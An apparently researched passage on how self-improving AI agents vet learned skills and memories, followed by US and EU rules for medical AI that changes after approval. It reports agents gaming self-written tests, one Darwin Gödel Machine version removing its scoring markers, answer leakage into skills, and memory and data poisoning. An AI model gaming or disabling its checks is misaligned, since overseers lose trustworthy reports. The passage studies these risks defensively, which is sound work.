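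*Forget the Lineage* uses encryption keys to record what each memory was derived from. The system encrypts every memory, and it calculates the key to a derived memory, such as a summary, from the keys of everything the model had in view when writing it. Once the system destroys the key to a message, nobody can calculate the keys to memories written with that message in view. The system deliberately includes everything in view because nobody can be sure which messages affected the summary.

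The drawback is that a few deletions can destroy most of the memory. If each summary draws on n turns and the user forgets a random 1% of all turns, the chance that a summary loses at least one of its sources, and so becomes unreadable, is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

When 1% of turns are forgotten, a summary based on 10 turns has about a 10% chance of being erased. In the system's typical setting, a summary draws on more than a hundred turns, and forgetting 1% of turns erased 74.8% of the derived memories, the share expected if each drew on 137 turns. Many of the erased summaries probably contained nothing from the forgotten turns. An assistant could reduce the loss by writing each memory from fewer turns, but it would miss patterns that appear only across many conversations.

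Chen and colleagues found little evidence on how well any of these repairs work once an agent starts learning again. A repair has to close every route by which a planted note can affect the assistant, because an attacker needs only one. Most studies end once a defence has blocked an attack, so they don't test whether the note's influence would return a few sessions later.

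## An agent that tests each new skill before keeping it

An agent can fill its memory with bad advice by drawing the wrong lessons from its own work, even when nobody attacks it. Many agents now write a skill after finishing a task and reuse it, so one wrong lesson can affect many later tasks.

Voyager, an agent that plays the building game Minecraft, was an early example (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 wrote a small program for each task, such as crafting a stone shovel, and Voyager ran it in the game. A second copy of GPT-4 judged from the player's situation whether the program had achieved the task. If it had, Voyager stored the program as a skill. If not, the first copy revised the program, and after four failed rounds Voyager moved on to another task.

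With its stored skills, Voyager completed four unfamiliar tasks in a new world in an average of 18 to 21 rounds of prompting, compared with 26 to 36 without them. But the check established only that a program had done its own job once, not whether having the skill made Voyager worse at anything else. That risk was fairly small, because Voyager retrieved only five skills at a time and each was a program for a particular job. The risk is greater when skills are written advice that an agent reads before every task, because advice such as "Always reinstall the packages first" may fix one task and break several others.

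In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues at Tencent (2026) built a stricter gate for an agent of this second kind and called their method Verifier-as-Gatekeeper. They used Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 difficult tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands on a computer. An ordinary program grades the results. The agent learned from 50 of the tasks, the gate used 14 for its tests, and the researchers kept 25 for a final evaluation. In each of five rounds, the agent attempted each of the 50 tasks three times and wrote new skills from the records of its attempts.

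### What a new skill has to pass

A new skill starts in a store that the agent doesn't read. An ordinary program first checks that the skill is formatted correctly, with a name, a condition for using it and the advice itself. Next, in a replay, the agent attempts the 14 test tasks with and without the new skill. The skill passes if the success rate doesn't fall. Shang and colleagues accept a tie because the measurement is noisy and a skill that does nothing alone may help alongside others. Finally, a language model reads the skill once, looking for invented facts, unsafe operations and contradictions with existing skills.

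Two skills can pass all of this separately and still do harm together. Let g(A) be the change in the success rate when the agent gains the set of skills A. Skills a and b are jointly harmful if

g({a}) ≥ 0 and g({b}) ≥ 0, but g({a, b}) < 0.

For example, one skill might be advice to commit work before switching to another branch of a project, and another might be advice never to commit until all the tests pass. Either works alone, but an agent with both is stuck if it has to switch branches while a test is failing. Suppose it solves 8 of the 14 tasks with neither skill, 9 with the first, 8 with the second and 7 with both. Each skill would pass the replay, but the agent would solve one fewer task with both than with neither.

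A second gate therefore tests skills in combination. Trying every combination of 15 candidates would take 32,768 tests, so the gate builds a set one skill at a time. It starts with none, repeatedly adds the candidate that most improves the success rate on the 14 tasks, and stops when no remaining candidate improves it. Only the selected skills go into the agent's instructions. This method can miss skills that help only as a pair, such as instructions for starting a test server and instructions for using it, because neither improves the success rate alone.

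Shang and colleagues describe the replay as needing no calls to a language model, which is true only of the grading, because the agent attempting the tasks runs on one. If 35 candidates reach the replay in one round, testing them takes 35 × 14 = 490 attempts, compared with 150 attempts at the tasks the agent is learning from. The gated agent used about 0.3 million fewer tokens per attempt than an agent without the gates, probably because it had fewer skills to read. At that rate, it would take more than a thousand further attempts to save as many tokens as one round of testing uses, so the gates have to be justified by better results.

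Checking skills by reading them takes far less work than testing them. *SpaceMind* (Wu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for servicing satellites whose gate removes duplicate skills, filters unsafe phrases and ties each skill to one kind of task. The learned skills clearly helped in four of six groups of trials, but a gate of this kind cannot predict which groups will benefit.

The Tencent gates could also test skills written by strangers. The replay measures how a skill affects the agent's results, whoever wrote it, so it would work well for the instruction files from the first section, which were mostly harmless but unhelpful. Joint testing may matter even more for outside skills, since their authors didn't write them to work together. The replay would be less effective against malicious skills, which can stay inactive during a test. It would also have to run strangers' skills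 in a sandbox.

### Five rounds with and without the gates

The agent started with three hand-written skills, which gave it a success rate of 46% on the 50 learning tasks. The table compares its results when it kept every skill it wrote with its results when it kept only those that passed both gates.

| Round | Skills without gates | Tasks solved | Skills with gates | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
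| 1 | 35 | 48% | 5 | 52% |
| 2 | 68 | 60% | 15 | 58% |
| 3 | 105 | 62% | 25 | 62% |
| 4 | 141 | 52% | 30 | 68% |
| 5 | 179 | 50% | 37 | 72% |

Without the gates, the agent improved for three rounds and then lost most of its gains. Shang and colleagues think the agent followed bad skills in its tasks and also copied their mistakes into new skills, because it could see the bad ones while writing. The decline was steepest on the 17 hardest tasks, where the success rate fell from 53% in the second round to 35% in the fifth. The gated agent finished at 59% on those tasks, solving four more than the ungated agent.

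To find out which checks mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time and compared the results after five rounds.

| Check removed | Tasks solved | Skills kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 37 |
| Format | 70% | 37 |
| Replay | 62% | 45 |
| Model's review | 68% | 40 |
| Joint selection | 64% | 58 |

Most of the benefit seems to come from the replay and the joint selection, which is plausible because they are the only checks that measure what happens when the agent uses a skill. The differences for the other two checks were one task and two tasks, too small to show that either check helped.

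All these percentages come from the same 50 tasks, and their 95% intervals are about 30 points wide. The ungated agent's fall from 62% to 50% amounts to six tasks. Shang and colleagues argue that the overall pattern is better evidence than any single score, because the gated agent improved every round while the ungated one rose and fell.

If an agent's five scores varied only by chance, they would rise steadily 1 time in 120, and rise to a peak and then fall 14 times in 120. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the gated agent's improvement, but it could explain the ungated agent's decline. The final gap of 22 points between the two agents is also unlikely to be due to chance alone.

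The agent had also learned its skills from those 50 tasks, so a skill could record how to solve one of them. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the scores optimistic. On the 25 tasks kept for the final evaluation, the gated skills raised the same model's success rate by 12 points, from 32% to 44%, compared with a gain of 26 points on the learning tasks.

The 37 skills also improved results on the final tasks for four models other than the one that wrote them, without further training. GPT-5.4 improved from 44% to 56%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 48% to 56%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 32% to 40%, and a small Qwen model from 36% to 52%. But the paper reports no scores for the ungated skills on these tasks, so the results don't show how much the gates contributed.

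Another set of 200 tasks, each requiring a single command, allows a direct comparison. The agent solved 57.5% with the hand-written skills, 65.5% with the 179 ungated skills and 69% with the 37 gated ones. The gated skills' lead of seven tasks over the ungated ones could easily be chance, and the ungated collection, though supposedly contaminated, still did much better than the hand-written one. Shang and colleagues suggest that bad skills do less harm in short tasks, where mistakes have less time to build up.

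### Deleting bad skills and restoring a saved collection

After the fifth round, Shang and colleagues found and deleted eight harmful skills in the ungated collection. This recovered about 2 of the 12 points lost since the third round. Also deleting everything derived from those skills raised the recovery to nearly 7 points. In the third round, for example, the agent had written a faulty skill for resolving conflicts between versions of a file, and in the fourth it based two more skills on that one. Both remained after the researchers deleted the original.

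Shang and colleagues conclude that no later repair can restore the agent's earlier performance, but their results support this only for selective deletion. The agent's performance peaked after the third round, when it had 105 skills and solved 62% of the tasks. Reloading a saved copy of that collection would recover the peak, apart from noise in the test, but would lose any good skills from the last two rounds. The gated agent still finished 10 points above that peak, which is a better argument for the gates than the claim of irreversibility.

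*Self-Evolving Beyond Human-Crafted Experience for EDA Scripting* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes ZhuLong-SE, an agent that writes scripts for chip-design software and stores lessons from earlier tasks. After each round, the agent attempts 20 validation tasks, and the system keeps the new lessons unless the success rate has fallen by more than five points. The rate was 81% after the first round, 88% after the second and 80% after the third, so the system discarded the third round's 52 new entries and restored the previous 334. On 40 separate tasks, the restored version scored 80% and the rejected one 75.5%. The rollback seems to have been right, although scores varied enough between runs that the gap could be due to chance.

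The ungated agent at Tencent may have declined more because of the amount of advice it read than because of inherited mistakes. By the end, it was reading 179 pieces of advice before every task, and even sound advice can distract an agent. Liu and colleagues found that ZhuLong-SE's validation score fell from 88% to 80% when they put warnings about known mistakes into its instructions in advance, instead of letting it look them up after an error.

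*Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect with Recuris, an agent that handled customer service for a simulated shop. Recuris keeps a checked list of what remains to be done. It solved 84% of tasks when the software supplied a matching skill just before each important action, and 82% with the list but no skills. With the same skills in view at every step and no help choosing between them, it solved only 66%.

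The Tencent gates may therefore have helped partly by keeping the collection small. A fair test would compare the 37 gated skills with 37 chosen at random from the ungated collection, but the paper doesn't report one. Skill quality probably mattered too, because removing the replay added only eight skills but lowered the score by 10 points.

### Why a strict gate refuses good skills

Yu and colleagues also used a gate, and their results show how little a small test can reveal. A separate agent read records of failed attempts at 16 shop tasks and proposed changes to Recuris's memory. The gate compared the old and new memories on 12 other tasks, with four attempts at each. The remaining 86 tasks were reserved for the final evaluation.

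The accepted changes appeared to do little damage. Across all of them, the agent had previously solved 42 tasks on every attempt, and after the changes it failed at least once on 4 of these, or 9.5%. When the researchers ran an unchanged memory a second time, the agent failed at least once on 25.9% of such tasks. An agent that solves a task 93% of the time has a 0.93⁴, or about 75%, chance of succeeding four times in a row, so about a quarter of such tasks will seem to break when nothing has changed.

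Some of the accepted changes may have made the agent more reliable, but selection probably explains part of the difference. The gate accepted these changes because they did well on the same tasks, which favours changes that had a lucky run. The 9.5% is good evidence that the gate accepted no obviously disastrous changes, but weaker evidence that an accepted change is safer than no change.

Noise also caused the gate to reject good changes. On sets of 10 to 14 tasks, two runs of an identical memory differed by −12 to +11 points. Of the 18 changes the gate rejected, 17 scored within the range that an unchanged memory could produce. The gate rejected one change that scored 6 points higher than the memory it would have replaced, because the interval ran from −8 to +23. On the 86 final tasks, that change scored 12 points higher than the starting memory, with an interval from 5 to 19.

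The researchers also tried a run in which changes had to repair the failures they were written for but didn't have to pass the 12-task comparison. That comparison would have rejected two of the three changes, for apparent losses of 10 and 6 points, but on the final tasks all three versions scored 14.5 to 18 points above the starting memory. The gate would have blocked real progress here, though three changes are too few to show that an agent can do without one for long.

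Suppose an agent solves each of 14 tasks half the time, and a gate runs the agent once on each task with a new skill and once without it. The Tencent replay used a similar number of tasks. The table gives the approximate chance that the skill passes under a lenient rule and a strict one.

| Real effect of the skill | Passes if the agent does no worse | Passes if it solves at least four more tasks |
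|---|---|---|
| Success rises from 50% to 60% | 77% | 21% |
| No effect | 57% | 9% |
| Success falls from 50% to 40% | 37% | 3% |

The lenient rule admits more than a third of the harmful skills. The strict rule rejects nearly all of them, but also rejects four in five of the helpful ones. Changing the pass mark reduces one error only by increasing the other, and reducing both takes more testing. To accept 80% of the helpful skills and only 5% of the useless ones, the gate would need about 300 attempts with each skill and 300 without it.

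In thirteen runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a revised version of the benchmark used at Tencent, Yu and colleagues' gate didn't admit a single change meant to carry over from one task to another. They believe the tasks have too little in common for such lessons to help. The Tencent agent's 12-point gain on unfamiliar tasks suggests that some lessons carry over, although that gain amounts to only three of the 25 tasks. Another possible explanation is that Yu and colleagues' gate was too noisy to detect moderate gains.

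Their shop results are also some evidence that a memory can grow without getting worse. Eight accepted changes added 51 skills, revised two and removed none, leaving 17 pairs of near-duplicates. When the researchers took several skills out of one accepted version, its performance hardly changed. But their best shop memory held only ten skills, and the software chose when the agent saw them, so these results don't contradict the finding that an agent that had to read 179 skills got worse.

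Gates can also be too easy to pass. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) points out that most self-improving agents keep a change if it raises their score on a small set of problems, which they may reuse hundreds of times. With enough attempts, some useless changes will raise the score by luck. In one experiment with no large improvement to find, small language models using this rule adopted 13 to 21 changes to their own instructions per run, and 72% to 100% of those changes brought no real gain.

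PACE replaces this rule with a series of bets. It runs the old and new versions on the same problems and ignores any problem that both solve or both fail. It starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 whenever only the new version is right, and halves it whenever only the old one is. It accepts the change as soon as the stake reaches 20, so it doesn't need a fixed number of problems. If the new version is no better, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

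This protection can also block useful changes. A change needs at least eight wins to pass, because the threshold lies between 1.5⁷ (about 17) and 1.5⁸ (about 26), and a change that loses once needs ten. With 14 tasks and one attempt at each, a new skill would have to turn at least eight failures into successes. If the agent already solved seven of the tasks, no skill could pass. ZayxShawn used 40 problems, but when the available improvement was modest, PACE still gained only 14 points, compared with 18 for the simple rule.

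The evidence for PACE comes from one independent researcher's tests of small models that changed only their instructions. The 5% limit applies to each change separately, so an agent that tested 200 useless changes could still accept ten of them on average. The first section describes this problem with fixed error rates.

### Tests that the agent can't see or write

More testing doesn't help if the agent can store the answers. This is a particular risk in *HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), a Huawei system that improves an agent's instructions, skills, tools and code. The system lets the agent attempt its training tasks with the correct answers in view, then compares these attempts with its failed ones to find where the agent first went wrong. The model that proposes improvements could copy the answers into a skill, and the agent would then pass the next test because that test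 includes the tasks it has just failed.

HarnessEvolve has a separate model check whether a proposed change contains the failed questions and their answers. The model scores the change from 0 to 1, and the system rejects anything above 0.8. It also rejects a change that adds more than five worked examples to a file, since many examples can raise the score on familiar tasks without teaching a general method. The system sends rejected changes back for revision with an explanation.

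If a change passes, the agent is then tested on performance with it. It must do at least as well as before on the current batch of 40 tasks and lose no more than 2.5 points on either of the two previous batches. That limit is one task out of 40, so it will probably block some good changes, given the noise Yu and colleagues measured. The system saves every accepted version and periodically selects the one that does best on separate validation tasks.

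On a set of questions about telecommunications networks, the full system scored 86.9%, and it scored 80.1% without the check for leaked answers and excess examples. Removing the comparison with successful attempts lowered the score more, to 57.8%. Seeing the answers evidently helped the system find mistakes, so it made more sense to stop it from copying the answers than to withhold them. The check relies on a model's judgement, so it may miss a reworded answer.

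Liu and colleagues address the related problem that an agent may judge its own work too generously. ZhuLong-SE can test a script before submitting it, but only a hidden test decides whether the script is correct, and the agent learns only whether the script passed. Liu and colleagues argue that tests an agent writes for itself are no substitute, because the agent can game them. An agent that misunderstands a task may also build the same misunderstanding into its test.

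They measured the effect on stored lessons using records of 24 tasks that had failed the hidden test. When the system trusted the agent's own report of success, 12 of the 24 produced at least one lesson wrongly marked as verified. None did when the hidden result overruled the agent's report. The researchers did not measure how much the false lessons would have harmed later work. Still, treating half of all failures as sources of reliable advice is a serious problem, even if the agent isn't trying to cheat, as one version of the Darwin Gödel Machine did when it removed the markers used to score it.

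Hidden tests can become less reliable with repeated use. An agent that tries hundreds of changes against the same test will eventually keep some that passed by luck, even though it never sees the questions. A stranger can also copy the tasks and solutions from a public benchmark into a skill, which will then do very well in a replay. A company testing skills from a registry would do better to use tasks from its own past work. It would have to hide them from its agent and the skills' authors, and replace them from time to time.

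## The law on AI systems that change after approval

Nobody required the companies in the previous section to test their agents' new skills, and they could choose their own pass mark. A company must get a regulator's permission before selling medical AI. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged afterwards. This approach suits fixed devices, such as hip implants, better than software that can learn from new patients.

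One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a program that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious X-rays up the radiologist's queue. If new hospitals buy the program, it might miss more misplaced tubes there because their X-ray machines and patients are different. The obvious remedy is to retrain it on those hospitals' scans.

If the FDA had to approve every retrained version, the hospitals could wait months for each one. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found a median review time of 162 days for 168 AI devices authorised in 2024. At that rate, a manufacturer that waited for each approval could release about two versions a year, though the figure covers all kinds of application and a small update may go through faster. But if the manufacturer could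 release new versions without review, patients would depend on a program that no regulator had examined, and retraining on the new hospitals' scans might have made it worse at the old ones.

### Approving the test in advance

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA an option between these two. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, later changes consistent with the plan need no new application. In effect, the FDA approves the procedure for vetting updates once, and the manufacturer then applies it to each change.

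The statute sets two limits. First, the device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a manufacturer can't get a weak device approved by promising to improve it later. The second limit applies when a manufacturer seeks to market a device by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, as most do. The manufacturer must compare its device with the version of the older device that the FDA reviewed, not a version changed under a plan. Otherwise, a series of comparisons could lead to devices very different from anything the FDA had examined.

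The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan contain three parts, and the current edition (2025) keeps them. A manufacturer may propose another approach. Once the FDA has authorised a plan, however, departing from it generally makes the device illegal to sell, and the FDA can have the device seized.

The first part describes the planned changes. For each one, the manufacturer explains the reason for the change, how often it expects to make it, and whether people or software will carry it out. It also states whether every customer will get the same version or some hospitals will get their own. The FDA prefers a short list of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Suitable ones include retraining to improve accuracy, accepting images from other machines, and improving performance for a group of patients the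 device already serves.

The second part is a protocol for making each change, and it covers four stages:

- **Data.** The manufacturer says which hospitals and patients the new scans will come from, how experts will decide the right answer for each scan, and how it will keep the test scans away from the developers. The FDA also asks what would stop someone from maliciously adding or deleting data, which covers poisoning.
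- **Retraining.** The manufacturer says which parts of the model may change and what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or a drift in the data over time.
- **Testing.** The manufacturer sets the pass marks in advance. If a version fails and the plan itself is at fault, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the change.
- **Release.** The manufacturer says how it will inform users and monitor the new version. The FDA asks whether there will be criteria for a rollback.

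In the testing stage, the FDA wants the manufacturer to compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version. The comparison with the original matters because small losses add up. Suppose the program catches 90% of misplaced tubes, and an update may lower this by up to 2 points if it reduces false alarms. If the manufacturer compared each version only with the one before, five updates could lower the rate to 80%. Comparing each with the original as well keeps it at 88% or above, apart from errors in measurement.

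The third part is an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change, then considers how the changes affect one another and what they do together. The Tencent researchers in the previous section tested skills in combination for a similar reason. However, a manufacturer has to write this assessment before the changes exist, so much of it must be prediction.

### Feeding tubes inside the plan, collapsed lungs outside it

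In the FDA's example, the manufacturer plans to retrain the feeding-tube program to catch more misplaced tubes and work with more X-ray machines. The manufacturer collects new scans, retrains the model and runs the tests in the protocol. The retrained program reaches the target for misplaced tubes and does as well on the new machines as on the old ones. The manufacturer updates the product's labelling, records the change and releases the new version without applying to the FDA again.

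The test still takes a lot of data. To measure a catch rate of about 90% to within 3 points either way, with 95% confidence, the manufacturer needs roughly

1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.03² ≈ 384

Testing the system takes about 380 X-rays that show a misplaced tube. If one X-ray in 50 shows one, the manufacturer would have to go through about 19,000 X-rays from ordinary practice. It can instead search for X-rays with misplaced tubes, but the FDA will want to know how it chose them. A small hospital that wants its own version of the system may never have enough cases to test it properly.

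Next, the manufacturer uses the same images to teach the program to recognise pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air in the chest. Even though the new function is as accurate as the old one, the manufacturer must submit a new application, because the plan didn't cover pneumothorax and the addition could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness.

A manufacturer that can't follow the protocol for a change needs a new application, even if its plan lists the change. In another of the FDA's examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but needs a new application because it has to use a different method of deciding which answers are correct. The maker of a patient monitor also needs one if it wants to advertise that its retrained model can predict a crisis before it begins, because a plan can't cover an improvement that nobody foresaw.

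These cases are hypothetical, but manufacturers have used such plans. Fibresolve, which helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, received a diagnostic update under the plan the FDA had authorised with the original device. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the retrained version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and for correctly ruling it out. No patient's data could appear in both training and testing, and the new version could not do materially worse than the previous one in any of the patient groups tested.

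### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers have followed Fibresolve, though studies differ on how few. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, and *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported its figures. The preprint *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* covers radiology up to April 2026.

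| Study | Devices examined | With a plan | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dabek and colleagues | 794 AI devices, 2023–2025 | 43 | 5.4% |
| Almarie and colleagues | 168 AI devices, 2024 | 28 | 16.7% |
| *Evaluating Transparency* | 870 radiology AI devices, all years to April 2026 | 34 | 3.9% |

The last share is low partly because many of those devices are older than the plans. But the counts also conflict. The radiology preprint found 22 plans in 2025 alone, and Almarie and colleagues found 28 in 2024. The total of 50 is more than Dabek and colleagues found in three years. The studies may have identified plans differently, and the public records are unreliable. For 9 of the 34 radiology devices, the FDA's database and the device's own summary disagreed, and the researchers had to resolve the conflict by hand. All three studies support the conclusion that most new AI devices have no plan, but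 none of the percentages is very reliable.

Most of the changes planned for the radiology devices were retraining on new data, compatibility with more equipment, and improvements to the algorithm. These resemble the changes in the feeding-tube example.

### The European version

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that covers many uses of AI besides medicine, has a similar exemption for planned changes. High-risk systems, including many medical devices, must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements, before going on sale. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

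For systems that keep learning after they go on sale, Article 43(4) exempts changes from a new assessment if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Retraining the feeding-tube program for new hospitals could therefore be exempt if the provider had planned and documented it. Adding pneumothorax would change the program's purpose, so it would require a new assessment. The Act doesn't specify how precisely a provider must describe its planned changes, while the FDA has published 45 pages of guidance on this.

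Article 15 adds duties that apply whether or not a change was planned. One requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence what it later learns from. Suppose the feeding-tube program classifies a misplaced tube as correctly placed, and a busy radiologist agrees and records this in the report. If the manufacturer retrains the program on such reports, it learns its own mistake as the right answer. The FDA addresses the same problem in testing by asking whether the experts' errors tend to coincide with the device's.

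Article 15 also requires providers to protect high-risk systems against attack. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and tampering with pretrained components from outside sources. Because the article uses phrases such as "where appropriate", providers must decide how much protection is enough, which is hard when a few hundred planted documents can create a backdoor.

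None of these duties applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

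Medical devices must also comply with the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has its own rules about changes. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that this regulation has no direct equivalent of the AI Act's "substantial modification". An update that is exempt under the AI Act could therefore still need a new assessment under the Medical Device Regulation. A proposed reform would add change control plans to that regulation too.

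### What critics say about the plans

*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* objects that plans cover only changes that a manufacturer can foresee when it applies, and that manufacturers of innovative AI often cannot foresee them. The pneumothorax and patient-monitor examples show that the rules do have this limit, but whether they are too narrow is a matter of opinion. The FDA can judge a change in advance only if it knows what the change is and how the manufacturer will test it. A manufacturer can apply to widen its plan, and the FDA says it will then focus on what has changed most.

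A second complaint is that the public can see too little of the plans. According to Eglovitch, 72% of the plans in Dabek and colleagues' study publicly reported all four elements the researchers looked for, including how the manufacturer would notify users. The radiology preprint scored the published documents from 0 to 8 and found an average of 5, with some devices scoring 0. The FDA sees the full plan, and manufacturers may keep trade secrets out of the public version, so a sparse public document doesn't mean the plan is weak. However, hospitals can't check any pass mark that the public version omits.

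Tests fixed in advance may also miss a change in the patients. Suppose that the program must catch 90% of misplaced tubes. In the test, 90% of the cases come from large hospitals, where it catches 93%, and 10% come from small ones, where it catches 70%. Overall it catches

(0.9 × 93%) + (0.1 × 70%) = 90.7%,

so it passes. If small hospitals later supply half the cases, it will catch only 81.5%, and it would still pass the old test.

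The FDA anticipates this in its guidance and asks manufacturers how they will keep their data relevant as patients change, and how they will notice if performance declines in particular groups. In *Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices*, a presentation for the FDA, Paulsen (2024) quotes agency officials who say that AI should be monitored where people use it. It is unclear how much of this happens. The radiology preprint found no continuous monitoring and no set thresholds for retraining in any public summary, although the full plans may contain both. The FDA's database of adverse events won't fill the gap because, as *AEGIS* notes, nobody has to report a gradual loss of accuracy.

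Devices that learn continuously remain rare. The FDA says it will consider plans in which software makes changes automatically, and it suggests setting firm boundaries on those changes. But according to *AEGIS*, manufacturers generally lock their models once they are authorised, and even a change within a plan goes through controlled validation. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* attributes the preference for fixed models to the paperwork and cost of reassessment in Europe. That is plausible, but plans are available in the United States and little used, which suggests other reasons too, and Dabek and colleagues write of barriers that nobody has yet identified.

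They also call the low use of plans a possible "missed opportunity" to improve devices. The counts measure only how many devices have a plan, so they can't show whether those devices serve patients better. To find out, researchers would have to follow similar devices with and without plans for several years and compare how often each kind was updated and how accurate it stayed in ordinary hospitals.
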